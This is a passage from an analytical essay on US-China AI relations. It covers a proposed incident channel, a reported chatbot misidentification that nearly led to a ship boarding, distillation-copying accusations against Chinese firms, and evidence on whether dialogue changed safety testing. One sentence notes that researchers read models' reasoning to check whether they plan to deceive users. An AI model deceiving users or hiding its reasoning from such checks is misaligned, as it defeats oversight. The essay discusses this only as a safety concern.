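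The other incident involved a Chinese cargo ship. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), by the Chinese blogger Wang Zhiyuan (2026), retells a CNN story that American military analysts used a chatbot to study the ship in spring 2026. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for nuclear weapons bound for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the analysis and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. Wang thinks the scare led to the channel, but the only evidence is that CNN published its story two days before the New York talks.

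If the story is right, a phone call could have cleared up the mistake, but an officer who believes a ship is carrying nuclear parts has little reason to call the country that sent it. The channel would be more useful after such an operation had begun, when Beijing would urgently want to know whether the boarding was deliberate or a mistake.

Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the new channel could still be worthwhile, because the two sides can use it without trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share certain weaknesses. Sun would like it to have named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures.

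Even a good channel would operate only after something had gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), published by Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the talks much closer to actual tests and safeguards.

### Accusations of copying

American officials accuse Chinese companies of building better models by copying American ones through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

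On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of this kind and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". Engineers can find signs of copying in a company's usage records, such as thousands of linked accounts asking similar questions, but outsiders cannot see those records. It is also hard to measure how much of a model's ability came from copied answers rather than its developer's own work.

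The dispute weakens trust in hosted access because distillation needs only queries and answers. Hosted access otherwise looks like the safest way for the American group to share a model. Capping the number of queries would help less than one might expect. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made an open Chinese model much better at mathematics by training it on just a thousand questions, with worked reasoning copied from a Google model. The group would be safer if it returned only scores or short answers.

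Copying also gives companies a reason to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, because it is such good training material. Safety researchers want to read that reasoning to check whether a model is planning to deceive its users. When a company hides it, honest testers in both America and China lose access too.

Supporters of restriction see the accusations as evidence that Chinese companies will take advantage of any access they get. The accusations can also support sharing safeguards. If Chinese developers acquire abilities from the answers of American models, they may not acquire the monitors and filters that American companies run around those models. The United States then has more reason to want Chinese developers to adopt good safeguards.

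Bessent and He met 12 days after the accusation, so the dispute has not ended official contact. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that later meetings could take up distillation once the two sides trusted each other more. They may have to address distillation first, because American companies are unlikely to discuss the details of their tests with people they believe are copying their products.

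### Whether exchange has changed practice

The expert dialogues produced statements and the leaders agreed to further meetings, but no company has publicly credited any of these with a new test or a delayed release. Harjani expects the incident channel to change little about the competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. Meetings may do some harm if they let governments appear to be dealing with a danger while their companies carry on as before.

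Both examples in which exchange affected a developer's work involved public material. DeepSeek added safety details for a journal's referees, and IBM tested a safeguard on a Chinese dataset. These effects were modest, and neither example shows that a company held back or altered a dangerous model. They suggest that open publication has so far improved safety practice more than private talks have, or at least that its effects are easier to see.

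The lack of evidence about private talks is only weak evidence that they have no effect. A company that changed a test after a confidential conversation with a rival's engineers would have good reasons not to say so, particularly if it had to answer to the House Select Committee or the Chinese Commerce Ministry. Most of the official exchange is also only a few months old. Better evidence would be easy to collect. Developers already publish reports on how they test their models, and they could record where each test came from and what they changed after using it.

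Defenders of the talks, such as Sheehan and the former officials Chow quoted, would also reject the sceptic's measure of success, because they think it is valuable just to know what the other side is doing. On this view, an American who learns that a Chinese laboratory tests seriously for pathogen risks has gained something even if neither side changes its methods.

This benefit depends on the visitors seeing real practice, because a prepared presentation might teach them very little or mislead them. Hecker's hosts at Mianyang did not tell the Americans about that week's nuclear test, yet the Americans still learned a lot from their visits. An exchange about AI could be similarly valuable, but officials would need to check what they heard against what Chinese developers publish and how the released models behave.
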